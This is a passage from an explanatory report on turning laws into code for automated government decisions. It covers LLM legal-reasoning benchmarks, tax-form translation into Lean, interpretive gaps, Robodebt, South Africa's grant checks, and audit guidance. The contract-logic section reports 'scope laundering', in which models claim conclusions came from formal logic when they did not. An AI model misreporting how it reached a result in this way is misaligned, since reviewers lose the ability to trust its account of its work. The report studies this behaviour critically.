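Most of the failures disappeared within weeks. In April, the model still called Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right with the same prompt, and the newer Opus 4.7 got all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. On an insurance policy with five successive exceptions, GPT-5.4 got 56 of 58 cases right in March and all 74 in a larger set in April. The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18.

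These results suggest that an agency cannot rely on an old test of a vendor's model, which can change, whereas a stored program stays the same until somebody edits it. They give little support for the view that current models cannot follow nested exceptions.

Aethis's product scored 100% on all these tests, but Simpson and colleagues marked the answers against the same coded rules that the product ran. That method can't detect a mistake in the rules, so a rent-supplement program without clause 3 would also score 100%. The result for the 20 harder cases is somewhat more informative, because the researchers wrote down the expected answers before consulting the product.

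An early version of the study reported that GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got 7 of 11 insurance cases right. The researchers withdrew that result because no saved script could reproduce it and a new run got all 11 right. They had previously raised GPT-5.3's score on the same cases from 27% to 64% after discovering that their software had cut off some replies.

The company's best evidence comes from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests by outside researchers. The product was right on 94.8% of 949 cases from nine tasks. A language model first extracted facts from ordinary text, then the solver applied the rules, so the score measures both steps. On the task of deciding whether evidence is hearsay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.6% when it answered directly and 90.4% when it only extracted the facts for the solver. The stronger Opus 4.7 gained less, rising from 83.0% to 86.2%.

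The product's largest leads over Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were on three tasks that Simpson and colleagues had chosen because the rules have several parts. The developers had also seen the test cases for those tasks while writing hints for the product. On six randomly chosen tasks, the product's lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant. It clearly beat GPT-5.4, but much of that gap came from the prompt. On one contract task, GPT-5.4 scored 53.9% with worked examples in the prompt and 92.9% without them.

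### Turning a regulation into a checklist

Many regulations set duties rather than conditions for a benefit, and an auditor has to decide whether an organisation met them. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, have GPT-5 turn each provision into a code template with three parts:

- an applicable condition, which tests whether the provision covers the case;
- a compliance condition, which tests whether the organisation did what the provision requires;
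- an effect, which changes how other provisions apply, for example by lifting a duty to obtain consent.

The code refers to a checklist of factual questions. For each case, a language model answers each question "true", "false" or, if evidence is missing, "none", and the code derives the result from these answers. The system splits every question into who, what, when and where.

In one case under South Korea's data-protection law, an agency gave 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish details of the arrangement until October 2021. The law required that people be able to consult those details at any time. A model that assessed the case directly treated publication as sufficient. The checklist had a separate item for the date, which exposed the violation.

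A second model call scores the generated code and prompts corrections, for up to ten rounds. Without this step, the code did not run. More rounds did not always help, and at 14 rounds the score on the Korean cases was 16.3 points below the best result.

The researchers compared their method with four other formal representations. GPT-5 wrote the formal version each time, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, applied it to the cases. They used the F1 score, which falls if a system misses violations or raises false alarms:

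| Law | Direct answer by Qwen2.5-7B | Best other formal method | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| South Korean data-protection law | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

The Korean test used 406 real decisions by the country's data-protection regulator, so it is the closest of the three tests to an agency's own work. The system found 80% of the violations. That figure and its F1 score of 55.3 together imply that more than half of the violations it reported were false alarms. The cases were also tidier than the original files because GPT-5 had summarised them after the regulator's decisions.

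The method's advantage over stronger models was small. It scored 82.7% on SARA's yes-or-no questions, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 78.8% for GPT-5 answering directly. GPT-5 scored 92.7% on such questions when Kordjamshidi and colleagues gave it all the statutes, so the baseline here may have been weak. The improvement in a small model may be the more useful result. It scored 40.3% alone and 82.7% with code that a larger model had written once.

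The system reports a violation only if the facts establish one, so missing evidence counts in the organisation's favour. However, the system cannot distinguish absent evidence from evidence the model overlooked. Kim and colleagues suggest using the list of "none" answers to show a reviewer what information is still missing.

### From tax forms to 10,000 lines of code

The largest of these experiments starts from US tax forms and their instructions. A form divides the law into numbered cells, such as total interest or the refund due, and the instructions explain how to calculate each one. Han and colleagues keep that structure in the program:

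1. Ordinary software extracts the cells from the form and creates an empty function for each.
2. A language model fills in the functions from the instructions.
3. The program calculates a set of sample returns with known values for every cell.
4. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites that function and leaves the others alone. The system repeats this for up to 20 rounds.
5. The researchers freeze the program and test it on returns from a different source.

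The sample returns came from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. The final test used TaxCalcBench, a set of 51 federal and state returns that accountants wrote. The finished code covered 26 forms in more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language that can also express proofs.

For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38% of returns fully right when answering directly, without writing a program, and 66% when it also had web search. A program it wrote in one pass got 95% right, and 100% after it was repaired. These percentages correspond to 19 and 33 of 50 returns for the direct answers, and 38 and 40 of 40 for the programs. Because the two groups may have covered different returns, the gap between 66% and 100% is only approximate.

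Much of the difficulty comes from long calculations. Without web search, GPT-6 got 83% of cells right but only 38% of returns, because one wrong cell makes the whole return wrong. Some cells depend on a chain of 30 steps. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole chain would be right only 74% of the time (0.99^30).

The researchers compared their cell-by-cell repair with plain self-debugging, in which the model sees the results and revises the program as a whole. The table gives the number of returns that were fully right, calculated from the published percentages:

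| Model and tax year | One-pass translation | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, 2025 | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5, 2025 | 7 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2025 | 21 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2025 | 22 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Kimi K3, 2025 | 25 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2025 | 11 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
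| GPT-6, 2024 | 51 of 51 | 44 of 51 | 51 of 51 |
| GPT-5.5, 2024 | 15 of 51 | 37 of 51 | 18 of 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2024 | 47 of 51 | 39 of 51 | 47 of 51 |

Neither self-debugging nor cell-by-cell repair was consistently better. Self-debugging did better for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 on 2025 tax returns, and for GPT-5.5 on 2024 returns. Qwen 3.6 8B, a small model, got no returns right with any method.

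The 2024 results also show that self-debugging can introduce errors. GPT-6's first program passed every test return, but its self-debugged program failed seven of them. A change that fits the sample returns can break a calculation that those samples don't test.

GPT-5.5's poor result with cell-by-cell repair in 2024 came mainly from one cell, line 35a, which calculates the refund. The program got every return with a refund wrong, but the error did not affect the other returns.

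### Passing the tests without matching the law

A program can score perfectly on test returns and still be wrong for some taxpayers. Suppose a model codes the rent supplement with an income limit of 500 instead of 400. Tests with incomes of 380 and 900 would both pass. The error appears only in a test with an income between 400 and 500.

Tax programs have many more places for such errors. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a condition, such as the path for married couples. The sample returns that guided the repairs used only 44% of the branches. The test returns used 73%, so the final score would not reflect any errors in the other 27%.

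The accountants' returns were not entirely new to the system either. The model did not see them, but it got information about how the test worked, because the repair prompt mentioned a rounding rule that the reference program applies only to TaxCalcBench returns.

Han and colleagues looked for hidden errors in a sample of 50 cells that Claude Opus 5.5 had coded. They had Claude Code, a programming agent, try to prove in Lean that each cell always gives the same result as the corresponding cell in a reference program. It proved this for 43 cells and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. In six of those seven, the mistake was Opus 5.5's. In a Virginia form, for example, its code looked for the label "SpouseDOB" when the data used "SpouseDOB:", with a colon, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older. Only a test that included a spouse of that age would reveal the error.

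The seventh was a mistake in the reference program, which used $400,000 for qualifying widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions. A proof that two programs agree covers every possible input, which no set of test returns can do, but it would not have caught this mistake if both programs had contained it.

The tax agency writes the instructions to help people file, and they carry less legal weight than the statute. A program that follows them perfectly could therefore repeat any mistake they contain.

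### Accuracy, abstention or checkability

On short cases, the gain in accuracy from translation has mostly shrunk as models have improved. Kordjamshidi and colleagues' results for SARA's tax amounts show the change:

| Model | Direct answer | Translated facts, hand-coded statutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 88% |
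| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% |

GPT-5.2 is an exception, and memorised answers may inflate the newer models' scores. Still, translation is unlikely to make a strong model much more accurate for an agency with short, simple rules. The gain was large again on full tax returns, even with GPT-6, so the length of the calculation probably matters more than whether the subject is law. Some of the benefit may come from having code do the arithmetic, which alone fixed almost all the errors in Barbieri and colleagues' investment tests.

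A system can abstain without using formal rules. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted GPT-5's direct answers only if two of them agreed, 73 cases were right and 9 were wrong. Full translation into formal rules gave 53 right and 13 wrong. A system can easily abstain when a program fails to run, but that failure indicates bad code rather than a difficult case.

Coded rules are easier to check than a large language model's direct answers, and this advantage is the least likely to disappear as models improve. A programmer can fix a fault like the one in line 35a once, and the fix applies to every return. Lean can prove that a coded cell matches a reference for all inputs, but nobody can currently give a comparable proof about a model's direct answers.

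This advantage depends on someone checking the code. Ten thousand lines are too many to review casually, but each numbered cell has its own function, so a tax specialist can compare one small calculation at a time with the instruction it implements. The facts also need checking in every case. GPT-5 got 9 of the 100 SARA cases wrong even with hand-coded statutes, so Ana's city would still have to compare the entry for her child with the letter she sent.

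## Whether the coded rules are the law

Ana's city could check every fact and every line of code and still apply the wrong law, because a solver follows whatever rules it is given. *Fidelity* is how closely the coded rules match the law's meaning. High scores on tax returns do not measure it directly, because those tests compared the programs' answers with reference answers, not with the statute. The missing clause 3 was easy to recognise once somebody compared the coded rules with the law. Errors are harder to recognise when the programmer had to fill in something the law leaves open.

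### What counts as a full-time student

Clause 2 excludes full-time students but does not define "full-time". A program needs a test that gives a yes or no for every applicant. The programmer might use the college's enrolment status, which is available in a single data field, or might count anyone with at least 12 hours of classes a week. Clause 3 protects Ana under either test because she has a child. The choice matters for two of her classmates, who have no children and an income of 380 each:

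| Student | Enrolment status | Classes a week | Result by status | Result by 12-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Full-time | 10 hours | Refuse | Grant |
| Dev | Part-time | 14 hours | Grant | Refuse |

Both versions of the program are deterministic and cover every applicant without contradictions. A solver could find that the versions differ for Carla and Dev, but it could not establish which version matches clause 2. The derivation trace would not help either student much. Carla's would contain the line `full_time_student(carla)`, and her letter would cite clause 2, so she might never learn that the city had chosen between two tests.

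A court would probably consider why the council excluded students. If the council did so because a national scheme already supports everyone with full-time status, the enrolment test fits better. If it wanted to keep the supplement for people available for work, hours of classes matter more. The High Court of Australia took this approach in *Project Blue Sky* (1998), holding that a provision's context and purpose can require a reading that departs from its literal meaning.

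The city may not be able to get a court ruling in advance. Australia's federal courts, for example, decide only disputes about somebody's actual rights or duties, so an agency cannot ask them to approve its code. The agency has to pick a test, start deciding claims and wait for somebody like Carla to sue.

To put a 12-hour threshold in the law, the council would have to publish the text and vote on it, but a programmer can put the same threshold in the software without either step. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think it reasonable to treat such code as a form of law, and object that it receives far less scrutiny than legislation.

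### Open texture and discretion

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of general words *open texture*. In his best-known example, a rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but people could reasonably disagree about roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that better drafting cannot remove all such doubts, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they want in the ones they never imagined.

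A more detailed definition often replaces one question of interpretation with another. Once the city has coded the 12-hour test, someone must decide whether recorded lectures count as classes, and which week to measure if a student's timetable changes.

A fixed rule also risks fettering an official's discretion where a statute gives the official a choice. The meaning of a term like "full-time" doesn't raise this problem, because a court can settle it and every official must then apply that meaning.

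The rule against fettering still allows firm policies. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the British government could give grants for industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal and accepted that an authority may follow a policy precise enough to be called a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

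Ana's city could therefore set a standard award of 250 for its hardship grant, which can be any amount up to 500. But the program would need a way to send unusual claims to an official who is free to award a different amount. Otherwise, the city might be acting unlawfully even towards people for whom 250 is a sensible amount.

### Three people code the same statute

Governments and researchers often call publishing legislation as runnable code *Rules as Code*. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, describe how people long treated this work as largely literal translation, a view that recent research has questioned. If the translation were literal, competent people coding the same law separately should produce much the same program.

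Australian researchers tested this in late 2020 with three legally trained research assistants. In the first week, the assistants coded four sections of Australia's Copyright Act without contacting one another. These sections let people use protected works for purposes such as study or news reporting. In the second week, the assistants coded three different sections, but only after a two-hour meeting to agree on the key terms. The researchers compared each pair of coders with this formula:

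`similarity = shared items / average number of items per coder`

If one coder defined 40 terms, another defined 60 and they had 5 in common, the similarity would be 10% (5 divided by 50). The researchers calculated it for the terms and for the rules built from them. They then tidied the code, for example by standardising names and tenses, and measured it again:

| | Week 1, no contact | Week 2, after the meeting |
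|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, tidied | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, tidied | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures overstate the legal disagreement because they count some differences that don't affect the result. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. The program behaves the same way, but the formula counts the two versions as different.

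Some of the differences did concern the law. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition and another treated them as two, as an Australian court had done when it considered each word in turn. The Act also lists matters that "shall" be considered when deciding whether a use is fair. One of the three coders recorded them as ordinary conditions and left out the obligation to consider them.

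The experiment had only three coders and used different sections each week, so it cannot show how much the meeting helped. Agreement also does not show that the coders read the law correctly. If three coders spent two hours agreeing that "full-time" means enrolment status, their programs would match, but the council might still have meant something else. An agency might learn more from the disagreements, because each one marks a place where a lawyer should decide what the text means.

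### Contract clauses under strict logic

Coders also have to supply assumptions that lawyers make without noticing. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how often this happens in confidentiality agreements. They used ContractNLI, a public collection based on 607 real agreements. Each example pairs a contract clause with a statement, and a label records whether the clause supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The original labels reflected ordinary legal reading. The researchers relabelled a sample by strict logic, where P is the clause and H is the statement:

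- *Entailed*: P and not-H cannot both be true.
- *Contradicted*: P and H cannot both be true.
- *Neutral*: neither of these holds.

One clause covers all information disclosed, whatever its form. Most lawyers would conclude that confidential information may include spoken information. The researchers labelled that conclusion neutral because it depends on the unstated assumption that people can disclose information by speaking. A solver would need that assumption as an extra rule.

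The relabelling changed 109 labels: 71 from entailed to neutral, 18 from contradicted to neutral, and 20 in other ways. The paper is inconsistent about the sample size. Its text gives 400 relabelled examples, but the totals in its table add up to 500. The researchers then wrote further examples to reach 610.

The figure of 500 is probably right. The researchers wrote the extra examples to be entailed or contradicted, so the number of neutral ones should have stayed at 295. That is 48% of 610, the share the paper reports for its largest category. If 500 is right, applying strict logic changed about 22% of the labels, and 14% went from entailed to neutral.

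Two people labelled the examples and agreed 81% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, that is, whether the clause settled the question. A logician made the final choice in those cases.

The researchers then had five language models translate the clauses and statements into formal logic. In one arrangement, the same model reported what followed from its translation. In the other, the solver Z3 computed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time when it reported the result itself and 74.5% when Z3 computed it. The other four models also scored higher without the solver.

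Most of the shortfall in these scores must come from the translations rather than the solver's reasoning, though some labels are also doubtful. The labels follow strict logic, so Z3 would have scored close to 100% with faithful translations. Some translations did not run, and others included duties with no basis in the contract.

The models' reports were also unreliable evidence of formal reasoning. A model often labeled a statement as entailed or contradicted when Z3 returned "neutral" for the same translation. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*, because the model reasons informally and presents its conclusion as the result of the formal logic. It happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% with Qwen2.5-72B, although the Qwen figure falls to 28.6% when invalid translations are excluded. Newer models may do this less often, but an agency should still store the solver's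 output, because a model's statement that it applied the formal rules doesn't prove that it did.

### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

The law had already settled the question at the centre of Australia's Robodebt scheme, and the program applied a different rule. The scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as 2010–11. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, sets out the method:

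1. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records.
2. It divided that income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the earnings that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their earnings.
5. If they did not prove it, the agency demanded repayment.

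For a fortnight in which the person reported earnings of r, the method assumed undeclared income of:

`A / 26 − r`

Here A is the person's income for the year. Suppose Erin earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing. Her annual income of 26,000 averages 1,000 a fortnight, so the program calculates that she had 1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits.

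Suppose also that the benefit is 500 a fortnight, minus half of any income above 100. With an income of 1,000, Erin would have been entitled to only 50. The agency would demand 450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or 5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An expert who studied averaging for the Royal Commission into the scheme explained in The Conversation that many people on benefits do not earn so steadily. Students are especially likely to be affected because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

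Averaging was unlawful because the Social Security Act requires an assessment of what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual total cannot establish. The scheme also left recipients to disprove the debt, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier.

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In November 2014, a manager in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote in an email that averaging "does not accord with legislation", as quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's lawyers gave the same advice that month. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that a briefing to the human services minister in January 2015 also noted that the law might need to change. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March mentioned neither averaging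 nor the legal obstacle, and the committee approved it.

An outside review did not stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after public criticism and concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. The Royal Commission later found that officials had given the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice and falsely explained that it concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues in the policy department who were preparing the Cabinet submission. It found that the other four people had not acted corruptly. Even a complete log of the debt calculations would not have revealed the missing advice.

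The agency kept using averaging even though tribunals repeatedly rejected it in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government's top legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method were unlawful. That November, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

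Estimates of the number of victims vary, probably because they count different groups. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. The Independent reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and has been linked to multiple suicides, and that the government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved $475 million in compensation in June 2026, in addition to about $112 million distributed in 2022.

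Repeatability made the error worse, because the program applied the same division to everyone it selected. If an auditor reran Erin's case, the program would produce 5,850 again, and the debt would pass a deterministic check against the coded rule. Correct results for people with steady earnings would make the program look sound. If Erin found her old payslips, the agency could cancel her debt and leave the rule unchanged for everyone else.

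Applying the same rule to everyone did make the remedy simpler. Once the government accepted that averaging income could not establish a debt, it could cancel every demand based on averaging without first working out what each person had earned.

### South Africa: when a bank deposit counts as income

A pending case in South Africa concerns an automated test for "income". The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million adults with little or no income. Applicants must have less than about R624 a month. The agency in charge of the grant automatically checks bank accounts and government databases. Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in court.

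The parties in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) disputed the meaning of "income". The organisations argued that it means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and said that the government counted any money that reached the person's account. A check of the bank account can measure the total, but it cannot establish why somebody sent the money.

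Suppose Fana has no earnings, and his sister sends him R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The government's test counts that money as income and puts him over the limit, whereas he has no income under the organisations' test. The organisations also alleged that the check double-counted money moved between members of the same household.

As in Robodebt, the program used an easily obtained figure instead of the fact that mattered in law. But South Africa's regulations expressly authorised the automated checks, so the court had to consider whether the regulations themselves were lawful, as well as how the agency applied them.

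In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria struck down government regulations, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Gaffley does not read the case as a ban on automated decisions. The law firm Fasken (2025) reports that the court criticised outdated databases and blunt means tests, and required the government to let people submit new evidence when they appeal a refusal.

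Nobody has established how many eligible people the checks excluded. The organisations relied on a 2021 research report's estimate that the system wrongly rejected about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. But those regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the bank checks cannot explain the whole fall.

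*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations also point out that the agency rejected 99% of internal appeals. That figure is weak evidence that most refusals were correct, because applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal. Fana, for example, could not have used an appeal to explain what his sister's money was for.

The ruling is not final. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

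### What explicit rules can fix

Supporters of coded rules reply that officials make the same choices without anyone noticing. One caseworker might refuse Carla because of her enrolment status while another counts her hours and grants the claim. Writing the rule as code forces the city to choose one test, which Carla's lawyer can find and challenge. Coding can also expose a problem before the law takes effect. A report to Jersey's parliament (States Assembly, 2026) says a project there helped drafters correct errors in draft laws and helped policy staff check that a draft does what they intended.

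The choice is easy to miss. A reader who sees `full_time_student(P)` in the main rules may assume that it repeats the statute, and not notice the 12-hour test in another file. The officials who designed Robodebt knew its rule, and lawyers had identified the fault, but the lawyers' advice didn't reach the Cabinet committee that approved the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law, and that independent experts be able to examine the coded rules.

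Choosing one test also concentrates the risk. Suppose 1,000 students in Carla's position are all legally entitled to the supplement. If caseworkers are evenly split between the two tests, they will wrongly refuse about 500. If the city codes a single test, it will wrongly refuse either none or all 1,000. With an even chance of picking the right test, the expected number of errors is still 500. The advantage of coding is that one successful appeal can lead the city to correct every case, but only if it changes the rule. Australia's welfare agency did not change its rule after losing in the tribunals.

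Each coded rule can also cite the section it comes from, as official guidance advises, which would help a reviewer notice that clause 3 is missing. But a citation only shows where the programmer thought the rule came from, and the rule may still mean something different from that section. The 12-hour test would cite clause 2, which doesn't specify a number of hours. Robodebt's programmers could have cited the section on employment income for the averaging step, and the citation would have looked right.

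A more useful label would separate the words of the law from the agency's interpretation. For the 12-hour test, it could show which reading the city rejected, why, and who approved the decision. Carla would then have something specific to dispute, although a confident explanation could also make a doubtful reading look settled.

Open terms can also go to a person, who decides the case and records the reasons. The copyright coders did something like this when they marked vague terms with an asterisk to show that a person had to interpret them. Wang and colleagues suggest a more precise method for cases where a solver returns "neutral". Software would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. In the example about spoken information, the lawyer would have to approve only the assumption that speech is a form of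 disclosure.

Referral works only if somebody recognises that the term is open. Wang and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples, mostly about whether the clause had settled the matter. If the code treats every deposit as income, it only has to add the deposits up, so a programmer might not notice that there is a difficult legal question to refer to a lawyer. A referral system would have caught Robodebt's division by 26 only if somebody had first doubted that it was lawful.

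Too many referrals can also defeat the purpose of human review. In March 2023, 14 million people applied for the South African grant. Sending 1% of those applications to officials would create 140,000 reviews, or about 23,000 hours of work at ten minutes each. Officials under that pressure may approve the program's proposed decisions and record a standard reason.

If officials do have time to think, they may disagree, and Carla's result could again depend on who handles her file. The city could reduce these disagreements by giving officials access to earlier decisions and the reasons for them. It would still have to let officials depart from those decisions, because treating every earlier decision as binding could fetter their discretion.

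## What public-sector guidance and rules ask for

Ana's city would not have to design its safeguards from scratch. Governments have published detailed advice on coding legal rules and recording automated decisions, and some of it is almost twenty years old. But agencies are free to ignore much of the most specific advice, and the rules that do bind them often leave the contents of the record open. Five questions help in comparing the main documents:

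- Does the system keep an audit trail for each decision?
- Can somebody reproduce an old decision?
- Can people who don't program read the rules?
- Does each rule refer to its legal source?
- Does the agency have to comply?

### Australia's guide for hand-written rules

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide gives the fullest answers to the first four questions. It first appeared in 2007, when automating a decision usually meant writing out its rules one at a time. *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (McMillan, 2007), a speech at the guide's launch, described a veterans' compensation system that guided staff through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. The department estimated that 30% fewer officers were deciding 30% more claims, or about 86% more claims per officer.

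Following the structure of the legislation and citing the source of each rule, as the guide advises, also helps staff find the rules that an amendment affects when there are thousands of them. The guide recommends that people outside IT be able to read the rules, and that the staff responsible for the policy lead tests on cases with known outcomes. If coding exposes a contradiction in the law, the project's governing body should settle it consistently with the legislation. In Ana's city, this would at least bring the choice between enrolment status and 12 hours of classes to someone more senior than the programmer.

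Where the law requires backdated decisions, the system should be able to run old versions of the rules as well as store them. Under the guide, the choice of version depends on the dates when the law, policy or procedure changed. But version 15 of the rent rules corrected a coding mistake without any change in the law, so an officer who followed the guide literally might rerun Ana's claim on version 14 and refuse her again.

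The system should generate the audit trail automatically, from the coded rules and how they apply to the facts. A printout of the outcome is not enough. In the guide's checklist, the trail starts with the legal authority for the decision and identifies every decision point. It also shows who changed the record and, where privacy or commercial secrecy is a concern, who viewed it. Users should not be able to alter the trail.

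However, officials may edit the statement of reasons. A letter to Ana could leave out a complex calculation, as long as the audit trail contains it and she can get it on request. Such edits make letters easier to read, but they can also remove something important. If an official deleted a line showing that the program never considered her child, the letter would mislead her even though the audit trail was still accurate. Reviewers should therefore compare the letter with the audit trail.

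The guide also tells agencies to plan for large-scale errors before a system goes live. The options include suspending decisions, remaking them one by one and waiving debts for everyone affected. Agencies can probably arrange the authority and budget for repayments more easily before anything has gone wrong.

The checklist items are "not mandatory", although some restate legal duties on privacy and access to information. Agencies can still adopt the guide voluntarily, and Services Australia's *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025) lists the guide's principles among those the agency bases its decisions on. A claimant would struggle to enforce such a general commitment.

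### Similar performance or the same decision

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard for government AI uses firmer language but sets a different goal. Under *Statement 4*, which covers auditing, agencies "must" provide "end-to-end auditability", meaning that auditors can trace and inspect decisions and processes throughout the system's life. Most of the specific measures, such as recording the system's version, who modified it, on whose authority and why, are listed under the words "may include".

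Another optional measure is to turn the logging of inputs and outputs on or off as appropriate. An agency could therefore carefully decide to turn logging off, document that decision, and have no copy of a letter that a model misread.

The standard also mentions reproducibility, but defines it as "achieving similar model performance with the same dataset". Suppose the city retrains a model that gives yes-or-no answers, then tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 claims. Each gets 950 right, so their performance is identical. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 100 claims, and Ana's could be one of them.

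A team comparing models can reasonably aim for similar performance, since retraining seldom produces an identical model. But similar performance does not help an auditor who has to reproduce a particular refusal. The Ombudsman's advice to keep old versions working is much closer to what that auditor needs, although it is voluntary.

State guidance focuses more on the individual decision. The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* recommends that reasons include the date and version of the technology and a plain-language description of how it works. It also recommends a legal audit, preferably by lawyers, of how the agency interpreted the law when turning it into code. The auditors could question the 12-hour test for full-time students, which ordinary software testers would take as given.

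### Canada's scored assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess automated decision systems and publish the final assessment before putting a system into use. It covers systems that make decisions or help officials make them, whether or not the systems use AI.

The directive would still not cover Ana's city. At an event of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, the Canadian official Benoit Deshaies explained that it does not apply to municipalities or private companies. But it has influenced other countries. A British parliamentarian at the same event had based a private member's bill on it.

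The assessment is a questionnaire with points. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk and 41 measure safeguards, including audit trails. The department completes it once at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. If r is the risk score and m is the safeguard score, which can reach 77, the final score is:

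`r          if m is below 80% of 77`

`0.85 × r   if m is at least 80% of 77`

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score of 169, determines which of four levels the system falls into. A system with 45 risk points has about 27% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II, "moderate impact". If the department earns at least 62 points for safeguards, the score falls to 38.25, or about 23%, and the system moves to Level I.

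A department with 61 or fewer safeguard points gets no reduction, while one with 62 gets the full reduction despite missing 15 points. Falling to Level I also removes other requirements, because the directive sets them by level. Good records could therefore lead to less outside scrutiny, even though records are only useful if people examine them.

Another weakness is that the instructions tell departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it makes a system with unknown risks look safer.

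The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the revised questions on audit trails. They ask whether the trail:

- traces the legal authority for the decision;
- captures every decision or recommendation;
- identifies the key decision points and the exact version of the system;
- shows who the authorised decision-maker is;
- contains information that can help explain the decision.

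Another question is whether the decision points link to the relevant legislation, policy or procedure. No question covers whether the department can still run an old version, or whether the trail is protected against tampering. A department can answer "no" to any of these questions and still go ahead, losing only points.

### Where Canada's audit questions came from

The audit questions in earlier Canadian assessments closely resemble the Australian checklist. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a completed questionnaire for an unemployment-benefit tool, has several questions that are almost identical:

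| Topic | Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025 edition | Employment and Social Development Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | "Are all the key decision points identifiable in the audit trail?" | "Are all key decision points identifiable in the audit trail?" |
| Decision-maker | "Does the audit trail show who an authorised decision-maker is?" | "Does the audit trail show who an authorized decision-maker is?" |
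| Legal power | "the authority or delegated authority identified in legislation" | "the authority or delegated authority identified in legislation" |

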